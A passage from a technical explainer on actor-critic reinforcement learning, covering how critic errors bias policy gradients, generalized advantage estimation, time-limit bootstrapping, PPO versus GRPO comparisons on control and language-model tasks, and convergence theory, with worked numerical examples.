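| 4.05 | 4 | 5 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.225 (correct) |
| 4.05 | 6 | 5 | +1.35 | +0.45 | +0.225 |
| 14.05 | 6 | 5 | −8.65 | −9.55 | +0.225 |
| 4.05 | 6 | 7 | +1.35 | +2.25 | −0.225 |
| 4.05 | 5.1 | 4.9 | +0.54 | +0.36 | +0.045 |

Adding 10 to V̂(s) makes both TD errors negative but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does add noise, raising the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution from 0.45 to 4.55. In this example, the expected gradient is 0.225 times the difference between the critic's estimates for the two rooms (left minus right), so it has the wrong sign whenever the critic ranks the rooms in the wrong order.

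This is why a critic's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on the policy. If the true values are 4 and 5, estimates of 6 and 7 are each wrong by 2 but give the correct gradient. Estimates of 5.1 and 4.9 are wrong by only 1.1 and 0.1 but give a gradient in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues left open how the critic's error relates to the gradient's error. They noted that an answer would let developers train the critic on the kind of error that matters for the policy.

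An error of the same size in every state is harmless here, but it can mislead the policy when some actions end the episode. The value after an ending is 0 by definition, so the critic's error does not apply there. If a critic with γ = 0.9 overrates every other state by 3, the error favors actions that continue the episode over actions that end it by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Wen and colleagues give the gap for critics that estimate the value of each action, Q̂(s, a). If d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, then

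true gradient − critic's gradient = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a [Q^π(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)] ∇π_θ(a | s)

In the two-room example, the critic overestimates the value of going left by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the probability of going left changes by 0.25 per unit of its logit. The gap is −0.25 × 1.8 = −0.45, the change from +0.225 to −0.225.

They also prove that this gap is itself a policy gradient, for a second problem in which the critic's average TD errors replace the rewards. The left room's average reward is 4, but the critic predicts 6, so the average TD error there is −2. In the second problem, going left therefore has an expected return of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and going right has an expected return of 0, which gives a gradient of −0.45 on the left logit. Adding this to the critic's +0.225 restores the correct −0.225. Their method, Residual Actor-Critic, trains a second critic to predict the returns in this second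 problem and adds the resulting correction to the actor's update. In their experiments on a small tabular task and on simulated control tasks, corrections of this kind could improve both the learning speed and the final performance of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm. Because the second critic is also a learned estimate, it reduces the bias but may not remove it.

How long a critic error lasts depends partly on how it changes the policy. If the critic overrates the left room, the agent goes there more often and receives about 4 instead of the predicted 6. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward 4, the average error falls below 1 after seven visits, and the gradient regains the right sign. If the critic instead underrates the right room, at 3, the initial gradient is the same +0.225, but the agent visits that room less and less, so the data that would correct the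 estimate arrive more slowly.

### Waiting longer before using the critic

The agent can wait for more rewards before using the critic's estimate. The n-step estimate of the advantage uses n real rewards and then bootstraps:

Âₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ) − V̂(sₜ)

The n-step advantage estimate equals the sum of the first n TD errors, each discounted by its delay: δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₜ₊ₙ₋₁. On the commuter's drive, the TD errors were +5 at the junction, −4 − 4 + 6 = −2 at the exit and −3 + 0 + 4 = +1 at the petrol station. The one-step estimate of the motorway's advantage is 5, the two-step estimate is 5 − 2 = 3, and the three-step estimate is 3 + 1 = 4. The three-step estimate uses the whole drive, so it equals the return of −19 minus the critic's estimate of −23 at the junction.

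With an imperfect critic, the expected n-step estimate is

E[Âₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | sₜ, aₜ] = A^π(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿE[e(sₜ₊ₙ) | sₜ, aₜ] − e(sₜ)

With an n-step return, the misleading error comes from the critic's value estimate for the state n steps later. Discounting reduces this error when γ is below 1. The error also often matters less because the action at step t may have little influence on where the agent is n steps later, so the expected error is similar for every action. However, the return includes noise from n rewards instead of one.

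Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed and named, avoids the choice of a single n by averaging all the n-step estimates. The weights fall by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, with each extra step:

Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Âₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

The TD error δₜ₊ₗ appears, with a factor of γˡ, in every estimate that covers more than l steps. The weights of those estimates add up to (1 − λ)(λˡ + λˡ⁺¹ + …) = λˡ. The average therefore simplifies to

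Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

An implementation can compute this in a single backward pass through the episode. For the commuter with λ = 0.5, the estimate is 5 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25. At λ = 0 it equals the TD error (5), and at λ = 1 it equals the full return minus the baseline (4). When an episode ends, the estimate that uses the complete return gets all the remaining weight. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives this weight as λ^(D−1), where D is the number of steps left. With λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.81 when 5 steps remain and 0.08 when 50 remain, and it can become negligible in long texts.

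Averaging the n-step errors with the same weights gives the part of the critic's error that can mislead the policy under GAE:

(1 − λ) Σ_{k≥1} λ^(k−1) γ^k E[e(sₜ₊ₖ) | sₜ, aₜ]

The expression is zero when λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. In the two-room example, the only nonzero error is at k = 1, so the estimated advantage of going left is too high by 1.8(1 − λ). The expected gradient on the left logit is then 0.225 − 0.45λ.

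| λ | Estimated advantage, left | Estimated advantage, right | Expected gradient on left logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.35 | +0.45 | +0.225 |
| 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.36 | +0.45 | −0.2025 |
| 1 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.225 |

At λ = 0.95 the bias is a twentieth of its one-step size, because the episode ends after one more reward. In a long episode, the weights on later errors add up to (1 − λ)γ/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 that is 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the one-step estimate. The critic therefore keeps most of its influence at λ = 0.95, but through its values for states about 20 steps ahead on average. This helps when the effects of an action fade within that time. If the action leads to states that the critic overrates and the agent stays in them for hundreds of steps, most of the bias remains.

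### The critic's estimates as extra reward

The TD error has the same form as a shaped reward. Reward shaping gives the agent an extra reward for moving to states that a designer considers promising. A common form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. If Φ = V̂, the shaped reward equals δ. Schulman and colleagues point out that GAE is then a sum of shaped rewards, discounted more steeply, by γλ instead of γ.

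Over a complete episode, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel. The agent receives γV̂(s′) on entering a state and loses V̂(s′) one step later, when the discount factor makes that loss worth γV̂(s′) too. The commuter's −6 for the exit enters the junction's TD error as −6 and the exit's TD error as +6. Only the estimate for the starting state survives:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + … = Gₜ − V̂(sₜ)

This cancellation makes this kind of shaping, called potential-based shaping, a safe way to change a reward. But the terms cancel fully only when λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the gain from entering the state at step t + k has weight γ^kλ^(k−1), while the loss from leaving it has weight γ^kλ^k. The difference is (1 − λ)γ^kλ^(k−1), the same weight that multiplies the critic's error in the bias formula. At λ = 0, the actor receives the bonus for entering the overrated left room, but the later TD error of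 −2 does not count against the decision that led there.

Cutting off later TD errors makes sense when the critic is accurate. If the critic is exact, the TD error at each step captures that action's whole effect on future reward, and later TD errors average zero whatever the action was. The later terms then add only noise, so dropping them adds no bias. If the critic is inaccurate, dropping them also discards corrections for the critic's errors.

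### Bias, noise and the choice of λ

A good critic can greatly reduce the amount of data the agent needs, because it removes noise from the gradient estimate. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 8 in the left room, and equally likely to be 0 or 10 in the right room. With an exact critic and λ = 0, every episode contributes exactly −0.225 to the gradient on the left logit, whichever room the agent picks. At λ = 1 the average contribution is the same, but its standard deviation per episode is about 2.04, nine times the size of the gradient.

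When the critic rates the left room at 6, the one-step estimate keeps its low noise but has the wrong average. Wei and colleagues use the standard formula, in which the mean squared error of a gradient averaged over B episodes is the squared bias plus the single-episode variance divided by B. Here the error is 0.2025 + 0.2025/B for the one-step estimate (λ = 0) and about 4.15/B for λ = 1. The one-step estimate therefore has the lower error in batches of up to 19 episodes, even though it points the wrong way on average, and λ = 1 has the lower error in larger batches. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, and Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

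The discount factor γ also trades bias against noise. If the designers care about the undiscounted sum of rewards, setting γ below 1 biases the gradient even when the critic is exact, because it shrinks delayed effects. By contrast, setting λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues trained policies with trust region policy optimization at various settings of λ and γ. They found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because λ adds far less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate. The best results came from λ between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 runs, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. With λ = 0, they found the bias too large for good performance. For a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well, so bootstrapping did not always help.

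The critic can use the same mixture for its targets by adding its old estimate V̂(sₜ) to the GAE sum. Schulman and colleagues tried this and saw no difference from Monte Carlo targets. Developers can also choose different values of λ for the actor and critic. Wei and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the actor bootstraps to reduce noise, while the critic learns from complete returns.

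The order of the updates matters whichever targets the critic uses. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages and update the policy before they fit the critic to the same batch. Suppose instead that, after a single drive by the commuter, the critic updates first and moves its estimate for the junction all the way to the TD target of −18. The recomputed TD error is −12 − 6 + 18 = 0, so the actor learns nothing. The new V̂(s) depends on which road the commuter took, so it no longer meets the condition that makes a baseline harmless.

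### Treating a time limit as an ending

Some critic errors arise because the program computes the TD target incorrectly. Developers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so they can restart the agent from varied situations. If the program records such a stop as a true ending, it uses r as the target instead of r + γV̂(s′), as though no reward could have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls this a common mistake.

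A few wrong targets can have a large effect because bootstrapping spreads their errors. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying upright and can stay upright forever. With γ = 0.99, the value of being upright is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If episodes stop every 100 steps and all upright states look alike to the critic, one target in 100 omits future reward. The estimate then settles where V̂ = 1 + 0.99γV̂, which gives about 50, half the correct value.

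The error also affects the actor, because it hides differences between actions. Suppose that on the last step before the limit, the robot can take a steady step, which earns 1 and keeps it upright, or lunge, which earns 1.5 but makes it fall and ends the episode. The steady step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and the lunge 1.5. If the program treats the limit as an ending, they appear to be worth 1 and 1.5, and the update favours the lunge. Raising λ to 1 does not help, because the recorded return also leaves out the reward after the limit.

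The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only for training, the program should still bootstrap from the last state, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. In GAE, this means keeping the last state's value when the program resets the environment without a true ending. They tested the change with PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000, and PPO with the change reached far more targets than standard PPO.

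If the time limit is part of the task, no rewards come after it, so the value of a state depends on how much time is left. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time has to use the same estimate for situations with different values. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that cannot observe the remaining time can do no better than never jumping.

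Bootstrapping can also pass value to states from which the agent could never collect it in time. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" describes a grid task in which the agent has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20, and each move gives a reward of -1. If the agent cannot observe the time remaining, cells next to the larger goal are valued at 49, and other cells take part of their neighbours' value. Under the paper's formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal and no closer to the smaller one has a value of about 12. The agent cannot reach either goal from there, so it would do best to stay still and earn 0, but the learned policy moves anyway. Monte Carlo returns do not cause this error, because they contain only rewards that the agent collected.

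Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to PPO's input and compared it with standard PPO on simulated control tasks, most with limits of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, both versions improved at first, but standard PPO then levelled off. As its agent improved, it reached the time limit more often, so more episodes ended for a reason its input didn't show. With γ = 1, standard PPO often became unstable. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the version that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which is the best policy if only those 300 steps count.

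Setting λ to 1 removes the critic's bias only for episodes that run to a true ending. If the program stops an episode at step T, partial-episode bootstrapping adds γ^(T−t)V̂(s_T) to the advantage estimate, so any error in V̂(s_T) can mislead the policy.

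## How accurate trained critics are, and when the bias matters

Whether a critic's errors spoil training depends on their size and how it compares with the noise in the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured both the errors and the noise in agents trained to control simulated robots with PPO and trust region policy optimization. The agents used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 and collected about 2,000 steps of experience per update, the usual amount at the time.

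In their experiments, the critic fitted its training target well but missed the true values by about 50% on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The agents kept improving even though their gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient. The inaccurate critic was still useful as a baseline, since agents without a baseline earned almost an order of magnitude less reward.

A critic can fit its target and still be far from the true values because the target contains the critic's own estimates. With these settings, the estimates for later states carry about 83% of the target's weight in a long episode. Suppose every state is worth 100 and the critic estimates 50 everywhere. The target is then about 100 − 0.83 × 50 = 58, so the critic is 50% below the true value but only 14% below its target. Poor generalisation also contributed, since the critic's error against returns was small on its training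 data and large on new data. Some of the 50% may be noise, because returns vary by chance.

Ilyas and colleagues compared gradient estimates from 2,000 steps with a reference from ten million steps. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines were low, and sometimes zero or negative. They fell further as training progressed and were lowest on Humanoid, the hardest robot to control. The low cosines reflect noise, because the reference averaged the same kind of estimate over more data and would have contained any bias from the critic too.

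This kind of noise slows learning but doesn't stop it, because the noise points in a different direction at each step while the small correct component adds up. If the cosine between the estimated and true gradients averages 0.1, ten small steps of equal length gain about as much reward as one step of that length along the true gradient.

The critic could help for a similar reason, since even an inaccurate baseline can remove noise, as the commuter's baseline of −40 did. Ilyas and colleagues found that the critic reduced noise much less than a near-exact value function, which they fitted to five million steps from the current policy. With 2,000 steps, the critic's gain over no baseline looked small. But when cosines are low, a small gain can be large in proportion. Going from 0.02 to 0.1, for example, would make each step five times as effective. Their version without a baseline replaced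 advantages with plain returns, which also removes bootstrapping, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the baseline from that of bootstrapping.

One of their results suggests an error that more data would not remove. Late in training, steps that raised PPO's objective often lowered the true reward, even with several orders of magnitude more samples. The extra samples largely fixed this mismatch for trust region policy optimization. Both methods used the same λ, so the critic's bias alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

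### Bias, noise and batch size

Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off between bias and noise with a formula for the direction of the update. They focus on direction because common optimizers largely ignore the gradient's length. Squared error can also fail to show that the direction is wrong, as in the two-room example.

Their formula uses two numbers for each way of estimating the gradient. The alignment c is the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient, so it measures bias. The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

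cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

To see why, let m be the length of the average estimate. The batch gradient's component along the true gradient averages cm. Noise adds νm²/B to the average squared length, so the typical length is m√(1 + ν/B). Dividing the component by this length gives the formula, which is accurate when the length varies little from batch to batch.

Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 1,000.

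| Batch size B | With critic (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | Without critic (c = 1, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The two methods are equally accurate when 0.64/(1 + 100/B) = 1/(1 + 1,000/B). Multiplying out gives 0.64(B + 1,000) = B + 100, so 540 = 0.36B and B = 1,500. More samples reduce the noise but not the bias, so the critic's method can approach a cosine of 0.8 but never exceed it.

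With less bootstrapping, the critic's method might have c = 0.95 and ν = 300. The crossover would then be at about 6,200 trajectories. That may be more than a developer can collect, so a small bias may never matter in practice. If c is negative, as in the two-room example, larger batches only make the update more reliably wrong.

### PPO and GRPO in 1,200 training runs

Wei and colleagues tested this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, using the same objective for the actor and the same number of trajectories per update. The runs covered three settings:

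- **Control.** A small network learned to swing up a pendulum or to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot, run. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the whole reward arrived at the end. Each configuration had five runs.
- **Mathematics.** Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,000 problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Five other benchmarks served as the test. Each configuration had three runs.
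- **Terminal tasks.** Qwen3.5-4B issued commands to a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the final state of the machine. Each configuration had one run.

PPO's λ was 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the number of actions, so a larger α means less bootstrapping. At the start of a long episode, the complete return gets almost no weight with α = 0.1, 14% with α = 0.5 and 51% with α = 1.5. For a response of 4,096 tokens, even α = 0.1 gives λ ≈ 0.998.

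The table gives the outcome for each setting. "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO no longer led at 256 or any larger size, and the two tied at the largest size. Wei and colleagues counted a difference as a lead if it exceeded twice its standard error.

| Task | Length | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
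| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads |
| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |
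| Mathematics | Up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal | Up to 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

PPO outperformed GRPO at the smallest batch sizes in every task except the shortest pendulum task. GRPO caught up as batches grew, and it overtook PPO most often when PPO bootstrapped heavily, as the formula predicts. With longer episodes or the harder robot, GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO, or did not overtake it at any size tested.

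The average test scores of the language models, in percent, show how large the differences were.

| Setting and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
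| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Heavy bootstrapping lowered mathematics scores by about two points at a batch size of 1,024. With light bootstrapping, the critic's bias had no visible harmful effect, even in the largest batches. On the terminal tasks, the critic raised scores by up to 5.9 points when samples were scarce.

Much of the critic's benefit in the control tasks seems to have come from its role as a baseline. PPO with λ = 1, which does not bootstrap, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike GRPO, the critic also took the reward accumulated before the current action as an input, so it could subtract the effects of earlier luck, which remain in GRPO's comparison of whole episodes.

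Wei and colleagues checked the formula by measuring gradients in the control tasks, using about two million trajectories for each reference gradient. They estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median prediction error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO between updates 500 and 5,000, but it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavily bootstrapped PPO lost more alignment as training went on.

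The measurements also help explain why long tasks favour a critic. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions. When one final reward multiplies every action's score, each action adds noise. If the reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain return-based gradient is at most CH, where H is the number of actions in an episode and C bounds the average squared length of one action's score.

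A critic also takes compute, so the best choice depends on how much compute is available. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures leave out about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run would bring PPO to about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

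The terminal results are the least certain because their error margins cover only repeated tests of one trained model, and another training run could change the ranking. Wei and colleagues used one starting model in each language setting and did not vary the size of the critic. Their language-model critics also received reference solutions in mathematics and the grading tests in the terminal tasks, which developers cannot always provide. The gradient measurements cover only the control tasks, where training used fresh data and simple steps of fixed length. Language-model training used partly outdated data and a more complex optimizer, although its results followed the same pattern.

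### When an approximate critic gives the exact gradient

A critic can be wrong about values and still give the exact policy gradient if two conditions hold. Sutton and colleagues proved this in their 1999 paper on the policy gradient theorem, and Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis built actor-critic algorithms on the same idea.

1. The critic is a weighted sum of the components of the policy's score, Q̂(s, a) = w · ∇log π_θ(a | s), to which it may add any function of the state alone. Researchers call these components compatible features.
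2. The weights w minimise the average squared error (Q^π − Q̂)² over the states and actions of the current policy, with states weighted as in the policy gradient.

At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w is zero:

E[(Q^π(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)) ∇log π_θ(a | s)] = 0

The left side equals the gap between the true gradient and the critic's gradient. Wen and colleagues' formula gives this gap for any critic. The remaining errors therefore do not affect the update.

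For example, suppose a single parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in two states that the agent visits equally often. The probability is 0.5 in both states, so the score is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A's true advantage is +3 in the first state and −1 in the second, and B's advantages are the negatives of these. A compatible critic multiplies the score by a single weight, w, so it has to give A the same advantage, 0.5w, in both states. The best fit is the average, +1, which is wrong by 2 in each state and has the wrong sign in the second.

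The expected gradient in each state is half of A's advantage, so the true gradient is the average of 1.5 and −0.5, which is 0.5. The critic's gradient is also 0.5, because its advantage estimate is +1 in both states. The errors cancel because the policy, like the critic, cannot treat the two states differently. Konda and Tsitsiklis concluded more generally that a critic needs to learn only the part of the value function that affects the actor's gradient.

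Critics in modern training rarely meet these conditions. A neural network with its own features is not a weighted sum of the policy's scores, and TD learning does not in general minimise the required squared error. The compatible features also change whenever the policy does, so the critic would need new weights after every actor update.

### What convergence results guarantee

When the gradient is inexact, theorists study how close training can still get to a good policy. According to *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024), Konda and Tsitsiklis were the first to prove that an actor-critic algorithm converges. Their proof covered the limit of infinitely many updates, while recent work bounds the result after a finite number.

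Mu and Klabjan split each update into three parts:

θ ← θ + α(∇J(θ) + noise + bias)

The noise averages to zero, and the bias includes the effect of the critic's error. Many proofs guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. This may be a saddle point, where some small change to the policy would still raise the return. Mu and Klabjan prove that actor-critic training can escape saddle points when the critic is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. Their bounds on the number of updates needed to bring the gradient's length below ε grow roughly as ε^−6.5 for the actor and ε^−8 for the critic, so halving ε multiplies them by about 90 and 256. Guaranteeing that training reaches the best possible policy takes stronger assumptions, such as separate parameters for every state and action.

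The bias depends on how much the critic learns between actor updates. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019) used this relation to derive early convergence rates in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed independent samples, which they acknowledged does not hold in practice. In their navigation experiment, the critic method that converged fastest led to a worse final policy than the slower ones.

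*Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an exact critic would help in small problems with a separate parameter for each state and action, and with an added reward for keeping the policy random. At the best policy for this objective, every action has an advantage of zero once the randomness reward is included, so with an exact critic the noise in the update vanishes as the policy approaches the optimum. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return then grows only as log(1/ε). With a learned critic, whose noise remains, it grows roughly as 1/ε.

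If the critic gets too few updates per actor update, its estimates keep a bias that further actor updates do not remove. Suppose each actor update raises a state's true value by 1, and each critic update removes a tenth of the remaining error. With one critic update per actor update, the error settles at 9, where each critic update removes as much error as each actor update adds. With ten critic updates, it settles at about 0.5. A policy change raises some values more than others, so this error can change how the critic ranks the next states. In Labbi and colleagues' experiments on small grids and random problems, raising the number of critic updates per actor update from 8 to 64 brought the policy's performance steadily closer to that achieved with an exact critic.

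Their guarantee describes how the need for data grows, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much a real run needs. The proof relies on a minimum probability for every action, and the bound on training time grows as this minimum shrinks. With four states that are equally likely as starting points, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on randomness, their formula gives a minimum of about 10^−4,500. The guarantee therefore requires far more updates than any run could perform, although the experiments worked with ordinary amounts of training.

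*A Unified Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of independent samples. The agent learns from one continuous trajectory, split into frames of T steps, and uses the critic from the previous frame. That critic is fixed before the agent takes the new actions, so only its estimate at the end of the frame causes bias. The average weight of this estimate is γ(1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T). With γ = 0.99, it is 0.99 for frames of one step, 0.63 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 2,000 steps.

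Dong and colleagues bound the critic's error by the sum of the error in fitting the last frame, the change in the policy since then, and the error that remains because a linear critic cannot represent every value function. Smaller actor steps reduce only the policy-change term. The proof assumes that, under every policy, the starting state has little effect on the agent's later states after a limited time, and that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. It also leaves an error from the missing factor γᵗ. None of the theorems by Dong and colleagues, Mu and Klabjan, or Labbi and colleagues covers PPO with neural-network critics.

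### Explained variance and its limits

During training, developers cannot see true values, so they often judge a critic by its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

Here G is the return that followed each state, and the variances are over all states in a batch. An EV of 1 means the critic predicted every return exactly, apart from a possible constant error. An EV of 0 means it did no better than predicting the same number for every state, and a negative EV means it did worse.

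A critic can score well by telling easy situations from hard ones, even if it misranks the states the agent must choose between. Suppose the agent must choose between a left and a right room in each of two buildings. The rooms give rewards of 14 and 15 in the easy building, and 4 and 5 in the hard one. The agent visits all four rooms equally often. The table compares two critics, using the one-step advantage estimate and γ = 0.9 as before.

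| Room | Reward | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy building, left | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| Easy building, right | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Hard building, left | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Hard building, right | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Explained variance | | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Expected gradient on left logit | −0.225 | +0.225 | −0.225 |

The returns have a variance of 25.25. Critic A's errors are all +1 or −1, with a variance of 1, so its explained variance is 1 − 1/25.25 = 0.96. But it ranks the rooms wrongly in both buildings, so every expected update favours the worse room. Critic B does not distinguish between the buildings, so its errors have a variance of 25 and its explained variance is 0.01. It still gives the correct expected gradient because the difference between its values for the rooms is correct, and its errors only add noise.

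Even an accurate critic can have a low explained variance, because some of the variation in reward is chance that no critic could predict. Suppose a language model has a 0.9 probability of solving each problem in one half of a set and a 0.1 probability for each problem in the other half. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, of which differences between problems account for 0.16. At the start of a response, an exact critic therefore has an explained variance of only 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

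Computing the score from bootstrapped targets instead of complete returns can also make it too high, because the critic's agreement with its own estimates then raises the score, as it did in Ilyas and colleagues' Walker2d runs. Where the agent can return to an earlier state, developers can test the critic's ranking of actions directly by trying each action several times from that state and comparing the average returns with the critic's estimates. This requires many extra episodes.

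In one comparison from Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, a large gain in explained variance brought little benefit. One critic saw the reference solution, while the other saw only the problem and the response. At the last token, the critic with the solution explained 97% of the variance and the other explained 53%. Near the start of a response, when much of the solution was still undecided, the two were almost identical. The models trained with these critics differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on validation problems at every batch size tested. Both runs used α = 1.5, so the actor relied heavily on complete returns and had less to gain from a better critic than it would have with heavy bootstrapping.

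## When the policy is trained to maximise the critic

PPO uses its critic to score actions that the agent has already taken. A critic that estimates Q̂(s, a), the value of each action in each state, can also show how to change an action. If the action is a number, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the slope ∂Q̂/∂a gives the direction that raises the estimated value. Training can move the policy in that direction, even toward torques that the agent has never tried.

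Training the policy to maximise the critic tends to steer it toward the critic's mistakes. The critic's estimate is the true value plus an error, Q̂ = Q^π + e, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. Moving uphill on Q̂ therefore leads toward both better actions and actions the critic overrates, and nothing in the update separates the two.

### Following the critic's slope

A deterministic policy μ_θ(s) outputs one action for each state instead of a probability for every action. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient of its return is

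∇J(θ) = E[∇_θ μ_θ(s) · ∂Q^μ(s, a)/∂a], at a = μ_θ(s)

This formula is the chain rule. The first factor is the change in the action per unit of each parameter, and the second is the change in value per unit of the action. If raising a parameter by 1 raises the torque by 3, and each unit of torque adds 2 to the value, the gradient for that parameter is 3 × 2 = 6. The formula is the limit of the ordinary policy gradient as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. Because it does not average over actions, it can need fewer samples, especially when the robot has many joints.

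The theorem assumes the true values, and Silver and colleagues warn that with a learned critic, the update may not move the policy in a direction that improves it. Suppose the true value of torque a is 10 − (a − 1)² and the current torque is 0, so the true slope is +2. A critic that estimates 10 − (a − 1)² − 0.1 sin(50a) is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its slope at 0 is 2 − 5 = −3, so the update lowers the torque when it should raise it.

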